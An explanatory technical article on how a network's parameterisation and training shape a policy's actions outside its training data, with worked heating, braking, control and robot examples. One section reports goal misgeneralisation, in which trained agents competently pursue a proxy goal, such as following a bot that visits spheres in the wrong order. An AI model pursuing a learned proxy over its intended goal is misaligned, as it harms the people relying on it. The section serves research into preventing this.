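# How the parameterisation of a neural network shapes what a trained policy does outside its training data

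## What a parameterisation is and why training leaves some actions open

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. A thermostat has a policy, and so does a language model, whose action at each step is its choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). In a neural network, the policy depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The parameterisation is the way the weights determine the policy. It consists of the network's architecture, the form of its inputs and outputs, and how the weights enter the calculation. Training adjusts the weights until the policy does well in the situations in the training data. Usually many policies do equally well there but can act very differently in other situations. The parameterisation has a good deal of influence on which of these policies training produces.

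### How training sets the weights

A system's state is the situation it is in. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to walk through mazes. The agent saw the maze as a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, could step up, down, left or right, and received a reward of +1 for reaching a certain object and −0.1 for every other step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase such rewards. In supervised learning, the data contain the right answers instead, and a number called the loss measures how far the policy's outputs are from them.

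The usual method for lowering a loss is gradient descent. It works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is the step size. Training repeats this step many times, commonly starting from small random weights. If training maximises a reward instead of minimising a loss, the steps go uphill. A state that never occurs in training adds nothing to the loss, and so nothing to the slope. The action in that state can still change as a side effect of training on other states, because the same weights compute the actions in every state.

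### Two heating rules that fit the same log

Suppose we want a controller to run an office's heating as the caretaker did. A log records whether it was cold or warm outside, whether it was morning or afternoon, and whether the heating was on. Every morning in the log was cold, every afternoon was warm, and the caretaker turned the heating on only in the mornings. Both "heat when it is cold" and "heat in the morning" fit every entry. On a warm morning the two rules give different actions, and we can't tell from the log which is right.

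Let *c* be 1 for cold and −1 for warm, and let *m* be 1 for morning and −1 for afternoon. The controller computes a score *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*m* and turns the heating on if the score is positive. The target score is 1 on cold mornings and −1 on warm afternoons. The squared error is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² for every entry in the log, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the log perfectly.

On a warm morning the score is *w*₂ − *w*₁. Training never changes this difference, because the loss has the same slope for both weights and so each step moves them by the same amount. If *w*₁ starts at 0.2 and *w*₂ at 0, they end at 0.6 and 0.4, and the heating stays off. If they start at 0 and 0.2, it comes on. If both start at zero, the score is zero, which doesn't determine whether the heating comes on.

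If the temperature is recorded as 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the controller can still express the same rules, since halving *w*₁ undoes the change. But gradient descent now moves *w*₁ twice as fast as *w*₂, so weights that start at zero end at 0.4 and 0.2. The score on a warm morning is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the heating stays off. Doubling the input for the hour instead would turn the heating on. The log and the training algorithm are the same in both cases, and only the parameterisation differs.

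A training objective that several policies satisfy equally well is underdetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The heating log gives one equation for two weights. Modern neural networks often have far more weights than training examples. In the general case described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), two settings of the weights both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data, and which one training returns depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

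### Underspecification in practice

D'Amour and colleagues called the problem underspecification and showed that it affects working systems. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration *D* of an infection. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine that difference but not β or *D* individually. Two pairs of values that fitted the early data identically gave forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting procedure started.

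They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and code. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. On ordinary test images their accuracy was nearly identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The spread depended on the kind of corruption, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

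These identically trained copies did not fail in the same way, which suggests that misleading training data does not explain such failures.

The effect also appears in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech-recognition system built on a language model with six different seeds. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the word error rates of the six runs were within 0.04 points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that had scored best on the familiar recordings scored worst. All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's influence on gaps in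 error rate between demographic groups but did not eliminate it.

### Four sources of inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner arrive at one behaviour rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. At least four such factors are worth distinguishing.

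**What the architecture can express.** The introductory AI safety site AISafety.info gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines indefinitely. The curve fits reasonably well near the data, but far from it the curve falls without limit, while real energy goes up and down. More logging would not fix this, because no curve of this form can keep rising and falling outside the logged period.

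Architecture also affects how readily a network learns the behaviours it can express. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input, in small language models with 40 to 120 million weights. The smooth curve GeLU gave better results on ordinary text and code, and the kinked curve ReLU gave better results on mathematics. The tests used fresh data of the same kind as the training data, so the result concerns how well a network learns and gives little direct evidence about its behaviour off-distribution, in situations that were absent from the training data or very unlikely in it.

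The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the behaviour it produces, and many settings can produce the same behaviour. A behaviour that many settings produce is therefore more likely to appear when the weights are drawn at random, before any training. These probabilities are the prior over functions, which researchers study by sampling networks with random weights. For example, in the version of the heating controller with the doubled temperature input, when both weights are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 63% of the pairs that fit the log leave the heating off on a warm morning and 37% turn it on.

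**Implicit bias.** When the same version of the controller is trained by gradient descent from zero, it leaves the heating off every time. Implicit bias is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm and its starting point, without an explicit penalty in the objective. For a network in which only the last layer learns, D'Amour and colleagues note that gradient descent from zero selects the weights with the smallest L2 norm (the root of the sum of their squares) among all those that fit the data exactly. For the controller, these weights are 0.4 and 0.2.

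Researchers disagree about how much of a trained network's behaviour comes from the training algorithm and how much from the number of weight settings that would produce it. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved for a simplified class of networks that guessing weights at random until they fit the training data does no better than chance on new data once the network is wide enough. Gradient descent is known to do well in such cases. In very deep linear networks, however, guessing does perfectly. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that in small image classifiers the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The answer therefore probably depends on the network's width and depth and on the amount of data.

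Training can start from weights shaped by earlier training instead of random numbers. Bencomo and colleagues cite an experiment by McCoy and others in which a network learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples because its starting weights had been tuned on many related tasks. The same architecture normally needed about 20,000 examples. In their own study of 430 models, Bencomo and colleagues found that starting weights of this kind reduced the differences between four common architectures and sometimes removed them, which is some reason to doubt explanations based on architecture alone. Even with the tuned weights, every architecture did badly on tasks far from those of the earlier training.

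### What it means for a behaviour to be cheap

Researchers often say that training favours "simple" behaviours, but they do not all mean the same thing. They may call a behaviour simple because weights with a small norm produce it, because it has a short description, because a large volume of weight settings produces it, or because gradient descent learns it quickly.

The norm of a rule's weights depends on the units of the inputs. The rule "heat when it is cold", which ignores the hour, needs a temperature weight of 1 in the first version of the controller and 0.5 in the second. Which weights have the smallest norm also depends on the norm used. In the second version, the weights with the smallest L2 norm are 0.4 and 0.2, which give the hour some influence, while those with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) are 0.5 and 0, which ignore it.

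Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, use a version of it for features of a text, such as whether a certain word is present. They train a classifier to detect the feature and count the bits needed to transmit the classifier and the correct labels to someone who already has the texts. A low count also means the classifier became accurate quickly, so their measure combines short description with quick learning.

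*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) sets out to test a version of the volume hypothesis in which the relative volumes of different regions of weight space are the main factor, after the loss itself, determining which networks gradient descent produces. Functions with shorter descriptions may well occupy more volume. Pakman and colleagues review evidence that the probability of a function under random weights falls roughly exponentially as its description gets longer.

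However, networks with similar volumes can learn at different speeds. EleutherAI, a research group, trained simple networks on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) and estimated the volume of the region around each set of weights in which the network's outputs stayed nearly the same. Networks with ReLU and GeLU units had similar volumes, yet more of the GeLU networks "grokked", meaning they learned to solve unseen sums long after they had fitted the training examples. EleutherAI concluded that a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias. The experiment used one task and one way of estimating volume, so it cannot refute the volume hypothesis, but it makes it risky to infer from a large volume that a network will learn something fast.

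### Goal misgeneralisation and incompetence

A policy can fail off-distribution in two ways. Shah and colleagues illustrate both with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training an expert bot visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is capability misgeneralisation, in which the policy simply becomes incompetent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent moved around the obstacles as skilfully as before and followed the bot, collecting repeated penalties. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It was also the worse failure, since standing still would usually have earned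 a reward of 0 or 1 and following the bot earned a clearly negative one.

The reward in this example was correct throughout, because the agent earned it only for visiting the spheres in the right order. This separates the case from goal misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing. The definition from Shah and colleagues requires only that the behaviour in the new setting amounts to performing some other task well, and that the system could have performed the intended one. The network need not represent a goal internally. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a probabilistic test. The policy must earn a low reward in the new environment, and its path there must be more probable if it is maximising some reward than if it is an arbitrary, unoptimised rule.

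*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans ahead with a learned model of its environment and a learned estimate of reward. A better model would probably help the policy act more competently in new situations. But if the reward estimate is systematically wrong, a better model could also make the policy better at reaching the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralisation requires a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Langosco and colleagues think this condition is easy to meet, because complex environments contain many proxies. They think that whether a policy learns one depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on features the network learns more easily or because they bring reward more often during training.

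## Linear policies, where the untrained actions can be calculated

A linear policy multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. The heating controller was a linear policy, and a few lines of algebra gave its behaviour on a warm morning. Similar algebra works for larger linear policies, including some that act repeatedly and so influence the states that come next.

### One demonstration and two ways of writing the weights

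Suppose a policy sets a vehicle's braking force from two readings, the speed *s*₁ and the downhill slope *s*₂, all in arbitrary units. The force is *a* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂. The training data contain one demonstration, in which a driver at speed 2 on a slope of 1 braked with force 2. Any weights with 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 reproduce that force. The demonstration does not determine the policy's braking force at (0, 5), where the vehicle is stationary on a steep hill.

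Gradient descent on the squared error moves *w*₁ twice as far as *w*₂ at each step, as with the doubled temperature reading in the heating controller. If both weights start at zero, they stop at (0.8, 0.4), so the policy brakes with force 2 at (0, 5).

These are again the weights with the smallest L2 norm among all that fit. This holds in general when the weights start at zero, because each training step adds a multiple of some training state, so the weights are always a combination of training states. Any other exact fit differs from this one by a vector *z* that is perpendicular to every training state, because otherwise a trained action would change. *z* is therefore also perpendicular to the learned weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem the other fit's squared norm is larger by the squared length of *z*.

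Each weight can instead be written as *w*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ² − *v*ᵢ², with *u* and *v* trained in place of *w*. The policy can still express every linear rule, because the subtraction allows negative weights. All four numbers in *u* and *v* start at the same value α, so the weights start at zero. α is nonzero because gradient descent would be stuck if *u* and *v* started at zero.

Let *r* = 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2 be the error. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the numbers change at the rates

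d*u*ᵢ/d*t* = −4*r* *s*ᵢ *u*ᵢ  and  d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = 4*r* *s*ᵢ *v*ᵢ

Each number changes in proportion to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. Let *x* be −8 times the error added up over the training time. Then *u*ᵢ² = α²e^(*s*ᵢ*x*) and *v*ᵢ² = α²e^(−*s*ᵢ*x*), and subtracting gives

*w*ᵢ = α²(e^(*s*ᵢ*x*) − e^(−*s*ᵢ*x*)) = 2α² sinh(*s*ᵢ*x*)

The same *x* appears in both weights, and the demonstration determines its value. Putting the formula into 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 gives 2 sinh 2*x* + sinh *x* = 1/α², so *x* is about 0.20 for α = 1, 2.28 for α = 0.1 and 4.60 for α = 0.01. The table shows the resulting policies, which all brake with force 2 at the demonstrated state.

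| Training | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Force at (0, 5) | Force at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, from zero | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| *u*² − *v*², α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| *u*² − *v*², α = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| *u*² − *v*², α = 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

With the smallest starting value, the policy hardly brakes on the steep hill. Its braking depends almost entirely on speed, although the driver's one action was equally consistent with braking for the slope.

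The ratio of the two weights is sinh 2*x* / sinh *x* = 2 cosh *x*. It is close to 2, as in direct training, when *x* is small, and about 100 when α = 0.01. Smaller starting values need more growth before the policy fits the demonstration, so the ratio has more time to increase, like the ratio between the balances of two savings accounts that earn 2% and 1% interest. As α goes to zero, the weights approach (1, 0). Their L1 norm is 1, the smallest possible for an exact fit, while the weights from direct training have an L1 norm of 1.2.

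### How the starting scale selects a norm

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved this parameterisation for any number of weights and training examples. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one that minimises

*Q* = α² Σ *q*(*w*ᵢ/α²),  where  *q*(*z*) = 2 − √(4 + *z*²) + *z* arcsinh(*z*/2)

For small *z*, *q* is close to *z*²/4, so when α is large the minimum of *Q* is the fit with the smallest L2 norm. For large *z*, *q* grows like |*z*| log |*z*|. As α shrinks, the logarithm becomes nearly the same for all the weights that matter, so the minimum approaches the fit with the smallest L1 norm. The slope of *Q* with respect to *w*ᵢ is arcsinh(*w*ᵢ/2α²), and setting it equal to *s*ᵢ*x* recovers the sinh formula for the braking policy.

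Training with large α is called the kernel regime. The model's output changes almost linearly with its weights throughout training, so the model behaves like a simpler one with fixed features. Training with small α is called the rich regime, and Woodworth and colleagues showed that no choice of fixed features reproduces its L1 preference.

How small α has to be depends on the data. The general guarantee from Woodworth and colleagues is very conservative. For the braking policy, it ensures an L1 norm within 10% of the minimum only when α is below about 2 × 10⁻⁹, though α = 0.1 already comes within 5%. This larger α is enough because the speed in the demonstration is twice the slope. If the speed were 1.1, the two weights would grow at nearly the same rate, and α would have to be less than a trillionth for *w*₂ to fall to 0.01. A near tie between two explanations of the data is therefore hard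 to break by shrinking the starting weights, and an experiment with ordinary starting values may produce a solution between those that minimise the two norms.

The relative sizes of the starting values also matter, but only in the kernel regime, where the starting values are large. If the parameters that determine *w*₂ start twice as large as those that determine *w*₁, the weights in this regime end near (0.5, 1) and the policy brakes with force 5 on the steep hill. The weights still approach (1, 0) if the starting values are very small.

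Neither norm is better in general. On the hill, where the slope matters, the L1 preference produces a policy that lets the vehicle roll away, but the same preference helps when few of the inputs matter. Woodworth and colleagues considered data in which only *r* of *d* inputs affect the answer. A learner that minimises the L1 norm then needs on the order of *r* log *d* examples, whereas one that minimises the L2 norm needs on the order of *d*, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

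### Architecture can select a norm as well

The braking example changes how each weight enters the calculation and keeps the rest of the policy the same. Standard network architectures can have a similar effect. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares two kinds of network without activation functions, so each network computes a linear function of its input. In a fully connected network, each unit has its own weight for every unit in the previous layer. In a convolutional network, the units of a layer share one filter, a list of weights that slides along the input. If the filters are as wide as the input, both kinds of network can express every linear function.

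The networks learned to sort examples into two classes that a linear rule can separate perfectly. They used an exponential loss, which never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that a fully connected network of any depth tends towards the direction of the rule with the smallest L2 norm among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A two-layer convolutional network instead minimises the L1 norm of the weights' Fourier transform, which expresses the weights as a sum of waves, so it tends towards rules that use few frequencies.

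With two inputs, the difference between the networks is easy to calculate, because the Fourier transform amounts to the sum and difference of the two weights. Suppose the vehicle only has to decide whether to brake, and the training data contain one example, "brake", at (2, 1). The fully connected network tends towards weights in the direction (2, 1). The convolutional network minimises |*w*₁ + *w*₂| + |*w*₁ − *w*₂| subject to 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 1, which gives the direction (1, 1). At speed 1 on an uphill slope of 1.5, the state is (1, −1.5). The fully connected network computes a positive score and brakes, while the convolutional network computes a negative score and doesn't.

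The cause is that the layers' weights are multiplied together. If a rule's coefficient is the product of two weights *u* and *v*, the smallest possible value of *u*² + *v*² is twice the absolute value of that product. A preference for weights with small squares is therefore a preference for rules whose coefficients have small absolute values. In a convolutional network, each frequency has its own chain of weights, one per layer, so the preference applies to each frequency separately. With *L* layers, the smallest sum of squared weights is *L* times the sum of the frequency coefficients' magnitudes, each raised to the power 2/*L*. Deeper networks therefore more strongly favour rules that use few frequencies. In a fully connected network of any depth, the smallest sum depends on the rule only through its L2 norm.

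The proofs assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the direction of the weights converges. For more than two layers, they show only that a convolutional network reaches a stationary point of the penalty, which need not be its minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues also warned that the preference is more fragile with a squared loss, where the weights stay finite and their initial scale continues to affect the result. Architecture also made a difference in a regression experiment in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), where fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks followed different paths from identical starting coefficients.

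### A controller that influences its own training data

The driver's demonstration stayed the same throughout training, but when a controller acts many times in a row, its actions partly determine which states it visits. The slopes for the next training step come from those states. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, worked out how this affects the untrained actions.

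They used the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state *s* is a list of *D* numbers, and the system and controller follow the rules

*s*ₕ₊₁ = *A* *s*ₕ + *B* *a*ₕ  and  *a*ₕ = *K* *s*ₕ

The matrix *A* describes how the system moves by itself, *B* describes the effect of an action, and *K* contains the controller's weights. The cost of a run is the sum of the squared lengths of its states over a horizon of *H* steps, so the controller should bring the state to zero and hold it there. The controller is trained by policy gradient, which here means ordinary gradient descent on the total cost, starting from *K* = 0. The gradients are exact because the equations of the system are known.

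The training cost does not determine a unique linear policy when actions add nothing to the cost, the controller can move the state anywhere in a single step, and the starting states used in training do not cover every direction. From a training start *s*₀, the best controller brings the state to zero in one step and keeps it there, which requires *K* *s*₀ = −*B*⁻¹*A* *s*₀. In a five-dimensional system with one training start, this condition gives 5 equations for 25 weights.

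The assumption that actions have no cost matters. If they do have a cost, the best controller may cancel only part of the motion, and the state then moves through other directions that also affect the total cost. Razin and colleagues gave an example with an infinite horizon in which one starting state in training was enough to determine every weight. In another example with the same action cost, the state kept to its starting direction, and the problem stayed underdetermined.

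Extrapolation is measured by starting the system one unit along each direction perpendicular to the initial states used in training, and averaging the squared length of the next state. This average is divided by the same average for a "non-extrapolating" controller, which is optimal on the initial states used in training and gives zero action in every perpendicular direction. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means that the controller handles unseen directions perfectly. A second measure uses the excess cost of the whole run instead of the squared length of the next state.

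### Directions that training never visits

Razin and colleagues proved that the trained controller gives exactly zero action for any state perpendicular to every state visited during training (their Proposition 1). The proof follows the argument about smallest norms. The slope of the cost with respect to *K* is a sum of terms, each a column of numbers multiplied by a visited state written as a row. Each training step therefore adds only combinations of visited states to the rows of *K*. If *K* starts at zero, its product with a perpendicular state remains zero however long training lasts.

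In some systems, the states visited in training never leave the span of the starting states. If *A* and *B* are both the identity matrix, for example, the state changes only when the controller moves it, and in training the controller moves it only within that span. From a start perpendicular to that span, the trained controller outputs zero, so the state never changes and incurs the full cost at every step. If the system doubled its state at each step, the same zero action would let the state grow without bound.

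In the braking example, the state (1, −2) is perpendicular to the demonstrated state (2, 1). When *K* is trained directly, the policy applies zero force in that state, but the *u*² − *v*² policy with α = 0.01 applies a force of 0.98. Both policies were trained on the same data and started with zero output, so taking no action where there was no data is a property of training *K* directly, not of linear policies in general.

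### A system that visits every direction

In other systems, training reaches far beyond the starting state. Razin and colleagues built one in which *A* shifts the state round a cycle. Without any action, a state that points along the first direction moves to the second, then the third, and so on until it returns from the last to the first. Training starts only from the first direction, and the horizon is a multiple of *D*.

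Before the first training step, *K* is zero, so the system runs through the whole cycle. Each visit to a direction contributes to the slope in proportion to the number of steps remaining, because a correction would have reduced the cost at each of those steps. With *D* = 5 and *H* = 5, the five directions receive contributions in the ratio 5 : 4 : 3 : 2 : 1. With the step size used in the proof, one update cancels the motion from the first direction completely and the motion from the others by 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. This minimises the cost from the starting state used in training, so all slopes are zero and training ends with the other four corrections incomplete.

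In general, direction *d* keeps a share 2(*d* − 1)/(*H* + *D*) of its uncontrolled motion. A longer horizon sends the system round the cycle more often and makes the contributions more equal.

| Share of the motion left in direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 5, *H* = 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| *D* = 5, *H* = 20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Averaging the squares over the four unseen directions gives an extrapolation ratio of 0.30 for *H* = 5 and 0.048 for *H* = 20. Proposition 2 gives an upper bound of 4(*D* − 1)²/(*H* + *D*)², which comes to 0.64 and 0.10. The bound is higher than the actual ratios because it treats every unseen direction as if it were the worst one. When measured on the cost of the whole run, the exact ratios are even lower, about 0.15 and 0.02, because a state that starts in an unseen direction shrinks further at each step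 until it reaches the first direction, where the controller removes it. Extrapolation becomes perfect as the horizon approaches infinity.

The choice of cost function also matters. If the cost depends only on the component of the state along the first direction, the system incurs a cost only when it completes a cycle. Every link in the cycle then contributes equally to the slope, and a single update completely cancels all five motions, even with a short horizon.

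### Why the smallest norm is the wrong guide here

For the directly trained braking policy, the smallest L2 norm correctly predicted the untrained actions. In the control problem, it selects the controller that doesn't extrapolate. Razin and colleagues proved that this controller has the smallest L2 norm of all those with the lowest training cost. An action in a perpendicular direction needs its own weights, which increase the norm without lowering the training cost.

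In the shift system with *D* = 5, the non-extrapolating controller has a squared norm of 1, and the controller that extrapolates perfectly has a squared norm of 5. Policy gradient reaches a controller with a squared norm of 2.2 when *H* = 5 and about 3.6 when *H* = 20.

The supervised rule fails because it relies on the inputs staying fixed. An imitation learner that saw only the optimal action at the first direction would get no gradient from any other state, so starting from zero weights it would learn exactly the non-extrapolating controller. Policy gradient starts with the same weights and from the same state, but its early, poorly controlled attempts visit the other directions and change the weights there. Once the controller handles the training start well, it stops visiting those directions, so nothing reverses the changes. The untrained actions therefore depend on the states visited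 during training, including states that the finished policy would never reach from its training start.

Starting from a controller with a lower training cost can also lead to worse extrapolation. If training started from the non-extrapolating controller, the cost would already be at its minimum, so policy gradient would change nothing. Razin and colleagues left open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity.

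### Random systems and the limits of the proof

The identity and shift systems are hand-made extremes. For a more typical case, Razin and colleagues drew the entries of *A* at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√*D*. With probability 1, the first *D* states of an uncontrolled run then span the whole space, so if the horizon is long enough, training has something to learn from in every direction.

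Their Theorem 1 shows that a single training step improves extrapolation on average, by at least η*H*(*H* − 1)/*D* relative to the non-extrapolating controller, where η is the step size. But the proof holds only for minute steps, because the largest allowed η shrinks as the product of all odd numbers up to 4*H* − 1 grows. For *D* = 5 and *H* = 5, the guaranteed improvement is about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. A second part of the theorem covers individual systems instead of the average. With a horizon of only 2, it needs more than 12,000 dimensions to hold with 90% probability. The theorem applies only to matrices with entries drawn from a bell curve and does not cover later training steps or the cost of whole runs, so the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment.

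Razin and colleagues trained controllers for 100,000 steps in systems with *D* = 5 and *H* = 5, using 20 random seeds for each setting. Controllers trained in the identity system did not extrapolate, as the theory predicts. Those trained in the shift and random systems extrapolated substantially but imperfectly, and did better when the horizon was lengthened to 8. Much longer horizons often made training unstable at this system size, which limits how far lengthening the horizon can help. Controllers often extrapolated less well in random systems than in the shift system. They extrapolated significantly better when *B* and the cost were also random than when only *A* was. The theory does not explain either difference.

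### Neural-network controllers

Razin and colleagues then replaced the linear controller with a four-layer ReLU network, 50 units wide, and the linear system with two simulated machines. For each machine, they also trained a comparison network with an added objective that rewarded it for going to the wrong place from the test starts. The comparison networks still performed well from the training starts, so the training data did not force the good behaviour from the test starts.

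One machine was a pendulum that the controller had to balance upright. It was trained from two starting positions, each half a radian from upright, and tested from five much lower ones, including one hanging straight down. The paper shows the run with the median extrapolation cost out of five runs. In that run, the pendulum finished within about 0.04 radians of upright from every test position. An uncontrolled pendulum falls, so the controller had already encountered these lower positions early in training.

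The other machine was a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, which had to hover at a height of 1. Training used seven starts at heights between 0.75 and 1.25, and the tests used five starts at 0.5. Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation to lower starts as near-perfect, and measured by cost over the whole run it was, but the final states were more mixed. Three of the five test flights ended within 0.04 of the target height, one ended at 0.88, and one ended at 0.50, tilted and falling fast. When the researchers added starts at 0.25, performance declined with distance from the training starts but remained far better than that of the comparison network, whose quadcopter ended near the ground.

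Another quadcopter test fits the theory less well. One training start was the target position itself, and the other four were 0.5 below it and 0.5 to the side. The test starts were also 0.5 below the target, at horizontal distances of up to 1.25. The trained controller brought the quadcopter close to the target from all of them, although it was still moving quickly at the end in several cases. An uncontrolled quadcopter falls straight down, so it does not visit most of these positions the way the shift system visits its directions. Razin and colleagues concluded that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration. In a non-linear network, training on one state can also change the action in a state that shares no direction with it, so the exact rule of zero action no longer applies.

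In all these cases the early policy did almost nothing. The linear controllers started at zero, and a randomly initialised network usually has outputs near zero, so the system's own dynamics determined where the first runs went. A network with larger initial outputs also steers those runs. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) studies this effect in a toy model with very wide networks. A random network with fixed weights moved the system along smooth, nearly straight paths, whereas drawing new random weights at every step produced a wandering path that occasionally reached distant states. The parameterisation can therefore affect the untrained actions before training begins, by influencing which states supply the first slopes.

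## Robot and control policies outside the range of their training data

Many robots learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from recorded demonstrations. The policy outputs continuous quantities such as speeds, forces and positions, and the demonstrations cover only some of the states the robot may encounter. For linear policies, an exact formula gives the actions in the remaining states. Most neural networks have no such formula, but their units, the form of their output and any symmetry in their architecture restrict those actions enough to allow useful predictions.

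### How a network continues a curve

Suppose the correct action is *a* = *s*², where *s* is a single reading, and the demonstrations cover readings from −1 to 1. A ReLU unit computes max(0, *ws* + *b*), which is zero on one side of a threshold and a sloping line on the other. A network with one layer of such units adds up their outputs, so its action is a chain of straight segments. Many short segments can follow the curve closely where there are data, but beyond the last threshold the action continues in a straight line.

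The curve has a slope of 2 at *s* = 1. If the network keeps that slope, it outputs 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at *s* = 3, where the correct action is 9. A coarser network does slightly worse. If its segments join points on the curve that are 0.2 apart, the last segment has a slope of 1.8, so the network outputs 4.6 at *s* = 3.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) proves a general version of this for two-layer ReLU networks trained with a squared loss in the kernel regime, which here means infinitely wide networks and infinitely small training steps. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant at a rate of one over the distance. The theorem does not give the value of that constant, which depends on the training data and the direction. The answer of 5 therefore also assumes that the slope at the edge of the data stays the same beyond it. The slope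 may change, because some thresholds lie outside the data. A unit that is active below *s* = 2 and zero above it helps to fit the demonstrations, but it stops contributing at *s* = 2, so the slope changes there.

In experiments these bends made little difference. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of networks of various depths and widths outside the training range, and the coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect line, was always above 0.99. The networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings they also extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values well, which bends at zero but is straight along every ray from the origin.

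A neural network can extrapolate a linear rule badly if its training data don't cover enough directions. For a linear policy with *d* inputs, *d* independent states determine every weight. The corresponding guarantee for ReLU networks uses 2*d* states, a set of perpendicular directions and their opposites, because a ReLU network can have different slopes on the positive and negative sides of zero. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one input constant, the errors outside the data became much larger. A robot arm trained only on the right half of a table may therefore reach inaccurately on the left half, even if a single linear rule is correct for both.

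Other units continue the curve differently. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so a network with one layer of tanh units levels off far from the data. Two units are enough for the example. The policy

*a* = 3.5 + 2.07 [tanh(*s* − 1.24) − tanh(*s* + 1.24)]

stays within about 0.01 of *s*² everywhere between −1 and 1. At *s* = 3 it outputs 3.4, and it never exceeds 3.5. Larger tanh networks can fit the same demonstrations and level off at other heights.

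Robot policies often apply tanh to the output instead, to keep the action within the motors' limits. If the limit is 2, the policy is *a* = 2 tanh(*g*(*s*)), where *g* is the rest of the network. To match the demonstrations at *s* = 1, *g* must be about 0.55 with a slope of 1.33. If *g* is a ReLU network that continues at this slope, it reaches 3.2 at *s* = 3, and the action is 1.99. The action stays within the limit, but far from the data the policy tends to hold the motor at almost full force.

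| Form of the policy | Action at *s* = 3 |
|---|---|
| ReLU network that keeps its slope | 5 |
| Two tanh units | 3.4 |
| ReLU network with its output squashed to ±2 | 1.99 |
| ReLU network with *s*² as its input | 9 |

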